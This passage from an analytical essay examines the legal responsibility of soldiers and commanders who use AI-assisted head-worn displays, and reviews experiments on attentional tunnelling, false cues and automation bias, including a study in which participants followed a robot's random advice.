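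If the private obeys and the attack turns out to be a crime, the order may excuse him. Under the American rule, it does unless he knew the order was unlawful or a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. War on the Rocks describes how a military court applied this rule to Lieutenant William Calley, whom it convicted of killing Vietnamese civilians. The court found that even the most ignorant soldier would have known he could not slaughter people unable to defend themselves.

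The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, excuses a soldier for following an unlawful order only if he had a legal duty to obey it, he did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. A single attack on a clinic would more likely be a war crime, so the private could at least try this defence. The United States has not joined the court, but many of its allies have.

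The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) words the test differently in a teaching text for soldiers. Obedience is no defence if the soldier was aware, or could reasonably have been expected to be aware, of the circumstances that made the order unlawful. The marker matters a great deal under this test because it shows the private such a circumstance, even if he knows very little law.

Even a fairly accurate map can leave the private unsure whether a marked building is a clinic. Suppose, as an invented example, that one building in 100 in the town is a clinic, and that the map marks 90 percent of the clinics but also mistakenly marks 1 percent of the other buildings. Out of 10,000 buildings, the map would mark 90 of the 100 clinics and 99 of the other 9,900 buildings. The probability that a marked building is a clinic would then be 90/189, or about 48 percent. The private can't claim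 to know that the building is a clinic, but the marker has raised the probability so far above the original 1 percent that he can't reasonably ignore it.

The obvious step is to tell the sergeant. Army doctrine, which Maurer quotes, advises soldiers who believe an order is unlawful to try to understand it better, including by asking the person who gave it. A short warning also gives the sergeant information that his own display lacked. The order may well be lawful if he answers that gunmen are firing from the roof, but the private should refuse if he answers that he doesn't care whether the building is a clinic.

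The table applies these rules to four versions of the case. No version is clear enough to predict a verdict with certainty.

| What the private sees and hears | What he can say he did not know | Likely position if he fires |
|---|---|---|
| No marker and no visible sign of a clinic | That the building was a clinic | Strong defence, since he made an honest mistake of fact while under orders |
| A recent marker, no gunfire from the building and time to speak | Very little | Weak defence, because he could have asked |
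| A marker of unknown age and gunmen shooting from the windows | Whether the building still holds patients | The order is probably lawful, but he must still limit harm to anyone inside |
| A marker, a warning to the sergeant and the answer that he doesn't care | Nothing that matters | Almost no defence |

Refusing an order remains difficult even where the rules favour it. Maurer finds no exact definition of an unlawful order in US military law and no criminal penalty for failing to disobey one. A soldier who obeys is liable only for any crime he commits by obeying, while one who refuses may face trial and have to persuade a judge that the order was illegal. Maurer suspects that soldiers are less likely to question an order when it comes from a much higher rank, concerns a routine task, or comes from someone they trust. He bases this on his experience as an officer and lawyer, and says nobody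 has studied it. A marker gives the private a specific reason to speak up despite these pressures.

Markers could also change what courts expect of soldiers. If every soldier in a squad has a display, a judge may decide that a person of ordinary sense would have looked at it. That would be fair if the symbols are usually right and easy to see. If half the markers are years out of date, soldiers will learn to ignore them, and a court would have to decide whether that was reasonable.

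### What the captain should have known

The sergeant is responsible for the order he gave, and his captain may be responsible for failing to stop him, even though she gave no order. Article 28 of the Rome Statute (reproduced in Public.Law's *Rome Statute*) makes a military commander criminally responsible for crimes by forces under her effective control if she knew or should have known about them and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within her power. ICRC's *Command responsibility and failure to act* gives a similar customary rule, which applies in both civil wars and wars between states.

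This does not make her guilty of everything her soldiers do. The ICRC stresses that the law requires a superior to take only the steps within her power, though the law can also hold her responsible if she fails to keep herself informed. A shared map with a button that stops a squad's attack affects both parts of the test, because it gives the captain more ways to learn of a crime before it happens and more power to prevent it.

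Suppose the private's warning appears on the captain's screen 40 seconds before he fires. If she reads it and does nothing, a prosecutor can argue that she knew and could have acted. If the warning is one of 300 symbols and she is directing another squad under attack, the prosecutor will find it much harder to show that she should have known. The law can't reasonably require one person to watch nine squads at once. But switching off the feed would do little to protect her from blame, because a court could treat that as a failure to stay informed.

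She can't rely on punishing the sergeant afterwards either. Rulings of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, collected by the Case Matrix Network, hold that a commander who had reason to know a crime was coming and failed to prevent it cannot make up for that failure by punishing the offenders. The prosecution also does not have to prove that her inaction caused the crime.

A captain's most serious mistake may come before the fighting. *Duty of commanders*, in the Guide to Humanitarian Law, lists duties to make sure that subordinates know their obligations and to prevent violations. A captain who knows that the clinic map is a year old and sends out her squads without telling them has failed to give a warning that was well within her power.

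### The sergeant orders the private to hold

In the reverse case, the private's display marks a figure in a window as a threat, and the sergeant orders him to hold fire. The sergeant may know that the figure is a friendly scout or that a shot would reveal the squad's position, but he may also be wrong.

An order to hold is almost always lawful because it rarely requires anyone to commit a crime. *Yes, the law of military orders matters, and here's how* (2024) points out that lawful orders bind a soldier even when they offend his personal ethics or beliefs. The clinic marker gave the private a reason to doubt that the order was legal, but the threat marker gives him a reason to doubt that it is wise, which the law leaves to the sergeant to judge.

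Self-defence complicates this. The Rome Statute excludes criminal responsibility for a person who reasonably defends himself or someone else against an imminent and unlawful use of force, in proportion to the danger. The private might rely on this provision if he shoots and the figure turns out to be an unarmed resident. But the provision is hard to apply in combat, because an enemy soldier's attack on another soldier is usually lawful. It also does not settle whether his own army may punish him for breaking the hold, which depends on national law and the unit's rules for opening fire. Armies differ on how far a superior may restrict self-defence.

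Whether his belief was reasonable depends partly on the quality of the warning. If the private sees a rifle pointed at him, the red symbol adds little. It influences him most when he can see only a shape behind a curtain, which is also when he is least able to check it. He should report the marker to the sergeant in this case too, but not treat it as permission to disobey.

### What the device recorded

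After either incident, investigators would want to know who knew what at the time. According to the ICRC, a superior's knowledge cannot be presumed and has to be established from circumstantial evidence. Device records would be unusually detailed evidence of this kind, and could show when the clinic marker reached the private, whether it reached the captain, and what the sergeant said over the radio.

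The records would have gaps, however. A log can show that a symbol appeared on a display but not that the wearer noticed it, and soldiers under fire miss things in plain view. Nothing records what the sergeant saw for himself unless a camera was pointing the same way. Investigators might therefore give too much weight to the software's warning, because they can replay it, and too little to the sergeant's reasons.

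The computer should save what each person saw, since two devices can hold different copies of the map. A server's corrected version from the next morning would make it look as if the sergeant had ignored a marker he never received. For a language model, the army also needs to keep the original question, the answer, the data the model used and the software version. If someone later asks the model why it gave that answer, it generates a new explanation, which may sound plausible without describing what happened.

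Knowing that a record will exist also affects the sergeant's decision. If he orders a hold and the marked figure then kills a soldier, the log will show that he overruled a warning. If he lets the private fire and the figure was a civilian, he can cite the same warning as an excuse. Both possibilities push a cautious sergeant towards following threat markers, even when he has good reasons to doubt them. The clinic marker pushes him towards holding fire instead. An army can weaken these incentives by judging leaders on what they reasonably believed and by recording their reasons, even if only in a few spoken words.

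### Who configures the assistant, and for whom

Several people make choices before the private sees a marker. Someone compiles the list of clinics and decides how often to update it. Someone sets the confidence level at which the software turns a symbol red, and decides whether a clinic warning interrupts the soldier's view while he is aiming. If the system uses a language model, someone also writes its standing instructions, which the private may never read. Engineers at the contractor will probably choose many of the defaults, and specialists who connect the product to a unit's data will choose others.

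These choices determine whose aims the advice serves. Hepworth and colleagues describe a fictional case in which a robot vehicle evacuates an unconscious soldier. The vehicle offers three routes, and the fastest is best for the patient but could draw fire on the rest of the unit. The commander picks a partly covered route and tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. This may be the right decision, but the patient had no say in it. A private who asks his glasses for the safest way across a street could likewise get the route that is best for the company. He should at least know what the software is set to prioritize.

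As in the roadblock example, whoever sets the warning threshold passes their own values down to the soldier. The army could require a named officer to approve each configuration, including contractor updates, before an operation. That officer would then be responsible for the red symbols a soldier sees, much as a commander is responsible for a standing order.

### Meaningful human command

Debates about autonomous weapons have long centred on meaningful human control. Definitions vary, but they generally require a trained and well-informed operator, a real chance to intervene, a predictable system and clear accountability. Hepworth and colleagues argue that this requires too much supervision in war, because jamming can cut the link to the operator, a constant link gives the enemy more to attack, and waiting for approval loses the advantage of the machine's speed.

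Hepworth and colleagues propose meaningful human command, which extends mission command to machines. A human states the purpose and the limits, and the machine chooses how to act within them. The approach has a practical advantage, because armies already assign responsibility through command and train officers to delegate. They accept that a machine cannot take part in the mutual trust that is central to mission command, but they expect commanders to develop confidence in the machine through testing and training.

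Their story also shows where the idea is most open to criticism. The commander tells the vehicle to notify him, with a recommendation, if a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the travel time. The vehicle may decide alone to slow down to reduce dust, which adds 2 to 3 percent. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 percent. The vehicle sends a report that doesn't get through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it. If the detour came on top of the slowdown, the trip took roughly 9 to 10 percent longer than planned.

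Hepworth and colleagues present this as mission command working well, but they wrote the story to end well. A good human driver might have done the same, since stopping in a dead zone could have killed the patient. But the commander approved a decision that he could no longer prevent. His limit would have been more useful if he had also said what to do without a link, for instance that the vehicle may add up to 10 percent if it cannot reach him. The vehicle would then have acted within its authority, and a detour beyond that limit would have been a clear breach.

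The same reasoning applies to agents that act for a soldier. Suppose the private tells his agent to keep watch on the clinic, and the agent assigns the task to a drone, which requests help from another machine. No step should give a machine more authority than the private had. If he may not order a strike, his agent should not be able to request one and have another machine accept it. Each request can carry the name of the person who started it and the limits he set, and ordinary software can reject anything outside those limits.

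### The machine as a teammate

Supporters of such systems often speak of human-machine teaming. RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made* describes the idea behind it, that people and machines process information differently and each can supply what the other lacks. The clinic marker is a good example, since the private knew something the sergeant had missed.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who has spent decades studying how people interact with machines, distrusts the term "teaming". With two computer scientists, she examined US military calls for research proposals from 2007 to 2023. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) argue that talk of teaming assures the public that humans will stay in control while helping to justify more automation. Their evidence for this is a small selection of funding documents, which shows more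 about how the Pentagon describes its plans than about how soldiers use machines.

Their argument also suggests a worry about responsibility, though they do not raise it about teaming themselves. "The human-machine team struck a clinic" leaves out the people involved. A fuller account would be that the staff sent out an old map, the sergeant gave the order and the private fired after seeing the marker. Someone can also deliberately use the machine to avoid responsibility. Modern War Institute's *The System and the Singularity* compares this to a comedy clerk who turns customers away by saying "Computer says no".

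Hepworth and colleagues reasonably reply that people decide to build, approve and deploy every system, so there is always a chain of human responsibility, whatever the machine is called. They would hold the whole team to account through military rules and training. This works well for discipline and correcting mistakes, but a criminal court has to convict individuals. The person who compiled the map may have been careless without intending any harm, the sergeant may never have received the marker, and the private may reasonably have believed the sergeant. A clinic could then burn without anyone having committed a crime, even though investigators can name everyone involved.

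*Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a policy brief, takes a middle position, treating agency, the capacity to act, as something that people and machines share when they interact. This is a sensible way to investigate the clinic case, because the marker, the missing update and the order all influenced the shot. It does not follow that people and machines share the blame, since only the people had duties.

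The word "teammate" may also affect how soldiers treat a machine. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in its programming. Soldiers might conclude that it likes him, treat it like the platoon's dog, and so be slower to report a fault. Hepworth and colleagues nevertheless suggest giving robots the equivalent of a rank, to show what each is suitable for and what information it should receive. A private could easily mistake that rank for a right to give him orders, so a plain label stating what the machine may do and who answers for it would be safer.

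## Laboratory experiments on cues in head-worn displays

A soldier may stop looking at something else when a marker appears on his display. Psychologists have studied this since the 1990s, mostly by asking people to search a scene for targets while a display marks some of them. The cues save a lot of time, but people who use them are more likely to overlook things that are not marked and often accept incorrect marks.

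A correct cue shortens a search because it leaves only one object to check. Without a cue, someone who checks similar-looking objects one by one finds the right one, on average, after checking about half of them. With *n* objects that each take *T* seconds to reject, the search takes about *a* + *nT*/2 seconds, where *a* is the time needed to confirm the target and respond. A correct cue reduces this to *a* + *T*. *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) estimates from earlier data that *a* was 4.6 seconds and *T* was 0.29 seconds. With those values, a cue would cut a search through 100 objects from about 19 seconds to about 5.

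The cue can also cause harm because the wearer saves time by not looking at the other 99 objects, one of which may be more dangerous than the marked one. Missing that object because the cue holds one's attention is called attentional tunnelling. The wearer may also accept the marked object as a target without checking it, because the display marked it, which is a form of automation bias.

### A cued tank and a missed bomb

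In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) tested eight civilians and eight Army personnel. The participants sat in a small room with hilly terrain projected on its walls and wore glasses that simulated a helmet display. Acting as scouts, they searched for tanks, soldiers and land mines, identified the tanks and soldiers as friend or foe, and reported each target's compass direction. While searching, they had to watch a bar on the display and press a button whenever it reached a mark.

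The display cued every tank, half of the mines and none of the soldiers. An arrow pointed towards the target and turned into an aiming frame once the target came into view. The cues were never wrong. In one trial out of ten, the scene also contained a nuclear device close to a tank or a soldier. The display never cued the device, but the researchers made it stand out more than the other targets and told participants that reporting it took priority over everything else.

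Mines were the clearest test of the benefit of cueing because the same object appeared with and without a cue. Participants found cued mines much faster than uncued ones, and just as accurately. Searches took about 5 to 15 seconds depending on the target, so the time saved was enough to matter in a firefight.

Participants were more likely to miss a nuclear device when it was near a cued target. They found it 72 percent of the time when it was near an uncued soldier, but only 53 percent of the time when it was near a cued tank. The Army personnel showed the same pattern as the civilians, so their training did not prevent the effect.

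The reason they missed it is less clear. Participants reported only one object per trial, so those whom the arrow led straight to the tank had less time to come across the device. Some may have stopped searching before they looked at the device, rather than looking at it without noticing it. Tanks and soldiers also differ in ways other than the cue. If stopping early is the main problem, teaching soldiers to keep searching after the first target may help more than redesigning the symbols.

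More recent evidence for tunnelling is weaker. Warden (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, ran three experiments in which participants searched for a routine target and for a less expected, more important one that the display never cued. The experiments used a desktop screen, an augmented-reality headset and a moving scene in virtual reality. Cues made the search more efficient in all three, but produced only a trend towards missing the important target. The 19-point gap from 1998 is therefore a poor guide to how often a soldier with a modern headset would miss something.

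A display can also draw attention away from a task the wearer is actively performing. In *Attentional Tunneling in Pilots During a Visual Tracking Task*, Van der Burg, Ledegang and colleagues (2024) put 18 Dutch military pilots in a flight simulator. They had to keep the wings level in cloud, using only an artificial horizon, while turning their heads to keep a moving target inside a circle on the display. The pilots steered the wrong way, making the roll worse, an average of 2.8 times when they had no target to follow, 3.9 times with a large circle and 4.9 times with a small one.

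The large circle was easy enough that pilots kept the target inside it almost all the time, but it still increased the errors. Instead of keeping wings level, an infantry soldier has to watch his footing, his weapon and the people beside him. The experiment suggests that aiming with the head could interfere with these tasks even when it feels effortless.

### Helmet or handheld

Many soldiers already carry a map on a phone, so an army choosing a headset needs to know whether it is better than the phone, as well as better than nothing. A helmet display saves the wearer from looking down, but it puts symbols in front of the scene he is watching. Yeh, Wickens and colleagues' *Head-Up vs. Head-Down* (2001) and Yeh, Merlo and colleagues' *Head Up versus Head Down* (2003) compared helmet and handheld displays while varying how precisely the cue located the target and how many symbols the display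 showed.

Warden, Wickens and colleagues review this research in *Visual Search in Augmented Reality* and conclude that people performed better with cues on a helmet display than with similar cues on a display they had to look down at. The helmet display also made them more likely to miss small uncued targets, but this drawback was smaller than the benefit. Attentional tunnelling was weaker with a handheld display, even when the helmet display kept its symbols aligned with the terrain.

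The difference matters more when cues can be wrong. Warden and colleagues describe an experiment in which soldiers received cues that were right 85 percent of the time. The soldiers did better with the helmet display than with a phone when the cue was correct, but worse when it marked something that was not a target. A likely reason is that a soldier who reads a cue on a phone has to find the object in the scene and therefore look at it properly, while an arrow pointing at the object removes the need to search.

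A National Research Council panel foresaw part of this trade-off when the US Army was developing Land Warrior, an earlier set of soldier electronics. In *Tactical Display for Soldiers* (1997), the panel warned that a helmet display could improve a soldier's knowledge of where distant units were while reducing his awareness of his immediate surroundings. It doubted that designers could eliminate this danger completely, and suggested considering arrangements such as distributing the display's functions among team members. A squad could do this by having some soldiers use the display while others watch their surroundings without it. That would be cheaper than equipping everyone, but soldiers without a display would depend on others to tell them what it shows.

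### Cues that are sometimes wrong

The 1998 cues were always correct, but no recognition software is. In *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), 16 military personnel piloted a simulated drone and searched for camouflaged targets. Some targets were cued, and the cues were correct either 100 or 75 percent of the time. The experiment also varied the realism of the terrain. *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention* (Yeh and Wickens, 2000) used a similar design with 16 military personnel, half of whom steered through the terrain.

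Yeh (2000), in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, found that participants noticed unexpected targets near a cued object more often when the cues were only partly reliable. People who know that a cue may be wrong presumably keep looking around. An army would not want less accurate equipment, but instructors could insert false cues during training so that soldiers get used to checking. Neither realistic images nor active steering directly changed how much participants trusted the display.

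Warning people that cues may be wrong does not seem to be enough on its own. Warden and colleagues' 2023 experiment used the HoloLens 2, a commercial relative of the IVAS headset. Fifty-six students looked at a picture of a toy-block object for five seconds and then tried to find it among 48 similar objects around a room. They searched without help, with an arrow pointing to the object, with a small map, or with a picture of the object that stayed in view. For half of the students, two in every twelve cues wrongly indicated a lookalike. The researchers had told these students that they could not fully rely on the cues.

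Without a cue, students chose correctly about 65 percent of the time. With the arrow, they chose correctly 89 percent of the time when the arrow was correct and 13 percent when it was wrong. The picture made them slower than having no cue, but it let them compare details. With the picture, they chose correctly 80 percent of the time when it was correct and 43 percent when it was wrong.

The imperfect arrow was still useful overall. If it is right in ten cases out of twelve, these figures give an accuracy of about 76 percent, against about 74 percent with the picture. If students followed the arrow just as readily at other levels of reliability, it would have to be right about 68 percent of the time to match unaided search. But all mistakes count equally in an average. For a soldier deciding whether to shoot, the picture's much higher accuracy when the cue is wrong could matter more than the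 lost time and the two percentage points.

Students who followed a wrong arrow took about 11 seconds on average, while those who correctly overruled it took about 41. A soldier under fire may not have the extra 30 seconds. The 13 percent figure is uncertain because each of the 28 students saw only two wrong arrows.

Software can also fail by leaving a target unmarked, and this appears to do less damage. In *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* (2018), which the Army's night-vision laboratory partly funded, Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues asked 140 civilians to click on every tank in a series of computer-generated landscapes. For one group the software left some tanks unmarked, and for the other it marked every tank but also put tank symbols over some houses. The share of correct marks ranged from 25 to 100 percent.

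Missing marks never made people worse at finding tanks than they were without help. They searched for longer and made up for the software's failures. Even a fairly small share of false marks made people miss more tanks than they did with no software, although every tank they missed had a symbol over it. People shown false marks were more than four times as likely to miss tanks as people with missing marks, and twice as likely to click on something that wasn't a tank. They also spent less time on each scene as false marks became more common, as if they were giving up. The effects were worse for distant tanks.

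The two groups nevertheless reported similar trust in the software. Asking soldiers what they think of a headset may therefore be a poor way to find out whether its false marks are hurting them. Monfort and colleagues warn against letting soldiers freely adjust the software's sensitivity, since fear of missing an enemy could lead them to choose a setting that produces too many false marks.

### What a mark means when few people are hostile

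Experimenters decide how often a cue is right, but in the field this depends on how many of the people in view are hostile. Suppose a headset scans 100 people, two of them hostile, and it detects 90 percent of hostile people and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. On average it flags 1.8 hostile people and 4.9 others, so a flagged person has about a 27 percent chance (1.8/6.7) of being hostile. The same problem arose with buildings on the clinic map.

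The same detector gives very different results elsewhere:

| Hostile people among 100 | Hostile people flagged | Others flagged | Flagged people who are hostile | Unflagged people who are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 27% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 9 | 4.5 | 67% | 1.2% |
| 20 | 18 | 4 | 82% | 2.6% |
| 50 | 45 | 2.5 | 95% | 9.5% |

The probability that a flagged person is hostile is *hd*/(*hd* + (1 − *h*)*f*), where *h* is the share of people who are hostile, *d* is the share of hostile people the software detects, and *f* is the share of others it wrongly flags. A flag multiplies the odds that someone is hostile by *d*/*f*, which is 18 here. In a market with two hostile people for every 98 others, a flagged person is still more likely to be harmless than hostile.

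The last column shows the opposite danger, that a person without a flag is hostile. In the market, such a person is almost certainly harmless, but in an assault where half the people in view are enemies, nearly one in ten people without a flag is hostile. A soldier who looks only at the flags may then overlook someone about to shoot.

These figures also affect how armies should train. On a range where half of the targets are enemies, a soldier learns that flags are right 95 percent of the time. If he then patrols a town where few people are hostile, using the same headset and software, most flags will be wrong. For flags to be right even 75 percent of the time, as the less reliable cues were in the 2001 experiment, one in seven people in view would have to be hostile.

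In the roadblock example, the stricter threshold for firing was a 90 percent probability that the person was hostile. A flag from this detector is enough to meet that threshold only where more than a third of the people in view are hostile. In most towns, a soldier would need other evidence to meet it, such as a visible weapon.

Even with stricter settings, most of the people flagged may not be hostile. Suppose halving the false-flag rate to 2.5 percent lowers the detection rate to 80 percent. If two people in 100 are hostile, only about 40 percent of those flagged will be hostile, and the software will miss twice as many hostile people as before. Scanning the same crowd repeatedly may not help much either, because a detector that mistakes a man's shovel for a rifle will probably make the same mistake again.

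### When the aid answers "unknown"

Some identification aids detect friends instead of enemies. A device on the rifle sends a coded signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. A reply means the target is a friend, and without one the aid reports "unknown". This could be useful because soldiers also had trouble telling friend from foe with IVAS, but users can easily mistake "unknown" for "enemy".

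The aid reports "unknown" when it receives no answer from a target, which may be an enemy, a civilian without a transponder, or a friend with a dead battery. Suppose friends' transponders answer 90 percent of the time. If 50 friends face 50 enemies and there are no civilians, the aid reports "unknown" for five friends and all 50 enemies, so about 91 percent of the unknowns are hostile. In a town with ten friends, two enemies and 88 civilians, it reports "unknown" for one friend, both enemies and all the civilians, so only about 2 percent of the unknowns are hostile.

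Experimenters have simulated such a rifle-mounted aid to test whether people rely on it appropriately. They measured response bias, a person's general readiness to call a target hostile, as distinct from the ability to tell targets apart. People who rely on the aid appropriately should be readier to call an "unknown" target hostile when that reply nearly always means an enemy, and more reluctant when it often means a friend. Participants adjusted their responses more appropriately when the experimenters told them how reliable the aid was than when they had to learn this from experience.

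This is encouraging because telling soldiers takes little effort. But a figure printed in a manual would not be enough, since the meaning of "unknown" changes with the number of civilians and friends nearby. Before a patrol, a leader could tell the squad, for example, that almost everyone they meet will show as unknown and that this is no reason to suspect them. Designers could also give the reply a neutral colour and wording such as "no answer", which describes what the device has detected.

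### Changes to the display that researchers have tested

One remedy is to fix a symbol to the object it marks instead of to a spot on the screen. In the 1998 experiment, participants who saw world-fixed symbols found the nuclear device somewhat more often, but the improvement was statistically clear only when the device was near an uncued soldier. Yeh and colleagues think symbols that move with the scene help people see the symbols and the scene as one picture.

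With world-fixed symbols, participants were less accurate at telling friendly targets from hostile ones, and the Army personnel took 0.6 seconds longer to do so. Participants also took longer to report directions because the compass scale lay along the horizon, out of view whenever they looked down. A mixed design that fixes target symbols to the world but keeps the compass on the screen could avoid this delay in reporting directions.

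World-fixed cues also need accurate positions. In Warden and colleagues' earlier experiment, the cues were always correct and the computer had the exact position of each object. People found objects in 4.9 seconds with a world-fixed arrow, 6.7 with a map, 9.2 with a picture and 10.2 without help. A position reported by another soldier may be tens of metres off, and an arrow pointing at the wrong window could be worse than shading across the whole building front.

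The evidence that removing symbols helps is mixed. Van der Burg and colleagues added more than 50 distracting shapes to the pilots' view and found no effect on either task. In Warden and colleagues' earlier experiment, moving the cue out of the centre of the view did not reliably help with any of the three cues, and it added about two seconds with the picture. The number of symbols probably matters less than whether they resemble or cover what the wearer is looking for. NUI Lab's *AR visual search and cognitive load* describes newer US Navy-funded sessions on how the density and placement of cues affect search time and errors, with a paper in preparation.

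Adding a second cue can help when the display is narrow. In Warden's 2024 experiments, people using the headset benefited most from a pair of cues, one showing which way to turn and the other marking the target. The pair also made them slightly more likely to follow the software when it was wrong. The arrow involved the same tradeoff, because making a cue easier to follow also makes people more likely to follow it when it is wrong.

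Showing the software's uncertainty can help soldiers decide when to check its advice. In one simulation of uninhabited-vehicle control, people who saw the software's confidence relied less on its advice when confidence was low. They also took longer to decide and felt a heavier workload in those cases, and their decisions were no better overall. A confidence figure is useful only if it accounts for how rare enemies are. A headset that reports "90 percent match" in the market may be measuring only how closely a man resembles its training pictures, while the chance that he is hostile is 27 percent.

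### From the simulator to combat

Most people in these experiments sat and searched for one target at a time. They were rested and not under fire, and their mistakes had no consequences. They wore or watched the displays for a few hours at most, so nobody knows whether months of use would make soldiers more sceptical of false marks or more dependent on correct ones. The samples were also small. Sixteen people are enough to detect a large effect but too few to reliably estimate how often soldiers would miss a threat.

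These differences could have opposite effects. The civilians who gave up on cluttered scenes had little reason to persevere, and a soldier whose life depends on the search would probably try harder. Monfort and colleagues accept this but point out that even motivated soldiers lose concentration during long periods without contact. Fear and exhaustion also leave less attention for checking, so soldiers could find the arrow even harder to resist than students did in a quiet room.

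None of these experiments used a language model. The basic trade-off probably still applies to newer assistants, because an arrow's effect on attention should not depend much on the software that placed it. The measured error rates do not apply to them, because error rates depend on the software, the sensors and the surroundings. An assistant that also explains its mark in fluent speech influences the soldier in a way that symbols alone do not.

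Simulated errors also differ from errors that an enemy causes on purpose. The experimenters spread wrong cues across trials without trying to exploit them. An enemy who learns what the software recognizes could put a dummy with a rifle in one window and wait in another. The squad's displays would all mark the dummy, and soldiers who might otherwise have covered different windows would look at that one.

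## Experiments and surveys on following machine advice

A cue directs a soldier's attention, but advice can also make him drop a judgement he has already formed. That helps if the machine is right more often than he is and hurts otherwise. A useful experiment therefore has to measure whether people end up right more often, as well as how often they change their minds.

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without checking it. It can lead a soldier to act on a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which people reject advice that is more reliable than their own judgement. A soldier with calibrated trust relies on a system as much as its accuracy in the current conditions justifies. Someone who follows advice nine times out of ten could therefore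 be showing automation bias or good judgement, depending on how often the advice is right.

### A robot that gave random advice

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants played the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. Half the photographs carried a symbol for enemies and half a symbol for civilian allies. Participants then saw one of the photographs again without its symbol, tried to recall which symbol it had carried, and rated their confidence. A robot agreed or disagreed, and they answered again. The robot then commented once more, and they either fired a missile or withdrew.

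The robot disagreed with participants in half of the rounds, whether or not they were right. It had told them that it could process such images, that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. Participants did not know that the robot was guessing, and they had no direct way to find out because they never learned whether an answer was correct.

In the first experiment, students in a laboratory worked with a life-sized humanoid robot or a projection of it. In the second, adults in the United States took part online, each with one of three robots on their screen. Neither experiment included soldiers. The participants had little at stake, as the students received course credit and the online group $4.50. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage after a drone strike. They also said that sparing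 enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so participants could not avoid harm by never firing.

| | Students in the laboratory | Adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions to fire or withdraw that went against the first identification when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
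| Answers that were right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed, people kept their answer about 98 or 99 percent of the time. Their confidence also rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, although the robot's agreement gave them no information.

The University of California, Merced, where Holbrook works, reported in a press release that accuracy fell from about 70 to about 50 percent. The lower figure covers only the half of the rounds in which the robot disagreed. In the other half, people kept almost all of their first answers, so their accuracy barely changed. If first answers were equally good in both halves, the students finished at about 63 percent over all rounds and the online group at about 53 percent. The advice lowered overall accuracy by only about half as much as the press release suggests.

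The robot's appearance made little difference. In the online experiment, people reversed 67.9 percent of their identifications when a talking humanoid disagreed and 65.1 percent when a box-like machine disagreed in text. A line of text on a soldier's glasses might therefore be almost as persuasive as a talking robot. The robot's perceived intelligence mattered more. The online group rated its intelligence for this task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9.

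Reversing an answer was therefore more reasonable than the word "overtrust" suggests. People have good reason to follow an adviser they believe is more accurate than they are. The belief was wrong, but participants had little to test it with, and even the frequent disagreement was weak evidence against it. If a person is right 70 percent of the time, an adviser is right 90 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree in about a third of rounds on average. They will disagree in six or more rounds out of 12 about one time in five.

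### When following advice improves a decision

Suppose a question has only two possible answers, a person is right with probability *h*, an adviser is right with probability *a*, and their mistakes are independent. The person keeps his answer when the adviser agrees, so the advice can change his accuracy only when they disagree. In that case, he switches to the adviser's answer with probability *s*.

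He is right and the adviser wrong with probability *h*(1 − *a*). Switching in these cases costs him *sh*(1 − *a*) in accuracy. The adviser is right and he is wrong with probability *a*(1 − *h*), and switching in these cases gains him *sa*(1 − *h*). Adding the gain to *h* and subtracting the cost gives a final accuracy of

*h* + *s*(*a* − *h*).

A person who is right 70 percent of the time and accepts 60 percent of the corrections from an adviser that guesses will have an overall accuracy of 0.70 + 0.6(0.50 − 0.70) = 0.58. In the cases where the two disagree, his accuracy will be 0.70 × 0.4 + 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.46. A researcher can therefore report a loss of either 12 or 24 points from the same behaviour.

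The next table gives the final accuracy of a soldier who is right 70 percent of the time without help.

| Adviser's accuracy | Soldier switches in 10% of disagreements | Switches in 60% | Always switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 68% | 58% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 72% | 82% | 90% |

A stubborn soldier with an excellent adviser misses out on 18 points of accuracy, almost as much as a gullible soldier loses with a useless adviser. Training soldiers only to be sceptical could therefore do as much harm as training them to obey the assistant.

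The rule assumes that people switch equally often when they are right and when they are wrong. They can do better by switching mainly when they are unsure. Students in the first experiment who reversed an answer had been about 49 percent confident in it, while those who kept theirs had been about 66 percent confident. The rule predicts that 46 percent of the students' answers would be right after a disagreement, but 53.8 percent were. That result would fit if they dropped about 53 percent of their right answers and 72 percent of their wrong ones. To break even with random advice, they would have had to be more selective, dropping wrong answers at about 2.6 times the rate of right ones.

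The online result, 41.3 percent, is harder to explain. The rule predicts 45 percent, and the result should have been even higher because Holbrook and colleagues report that this group was also more willing to drop wrong answers. The figures are consistent only if at least 75 percent of first answers were right in the rounds where the robot disagreed, compared with 65 percent overall. Until someone reconciles them, the reversal rate is the safer figure to quote.

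The rule holds even when a person and an adviser tend to fail on the same images, though it is easier to derive if their mistakes are independent. In either case, the difference *a* − *h* equals the share of cases in which only the adviser is right minus the share in which only the person is right. Shared mistakes are still dangerous because the machine's matching advice makes the soldier more confident in his error. For example, if the same smoke obscures the soldier's view and the camera's, the soldier and the machine may both misidentify a civilian as an enemy.

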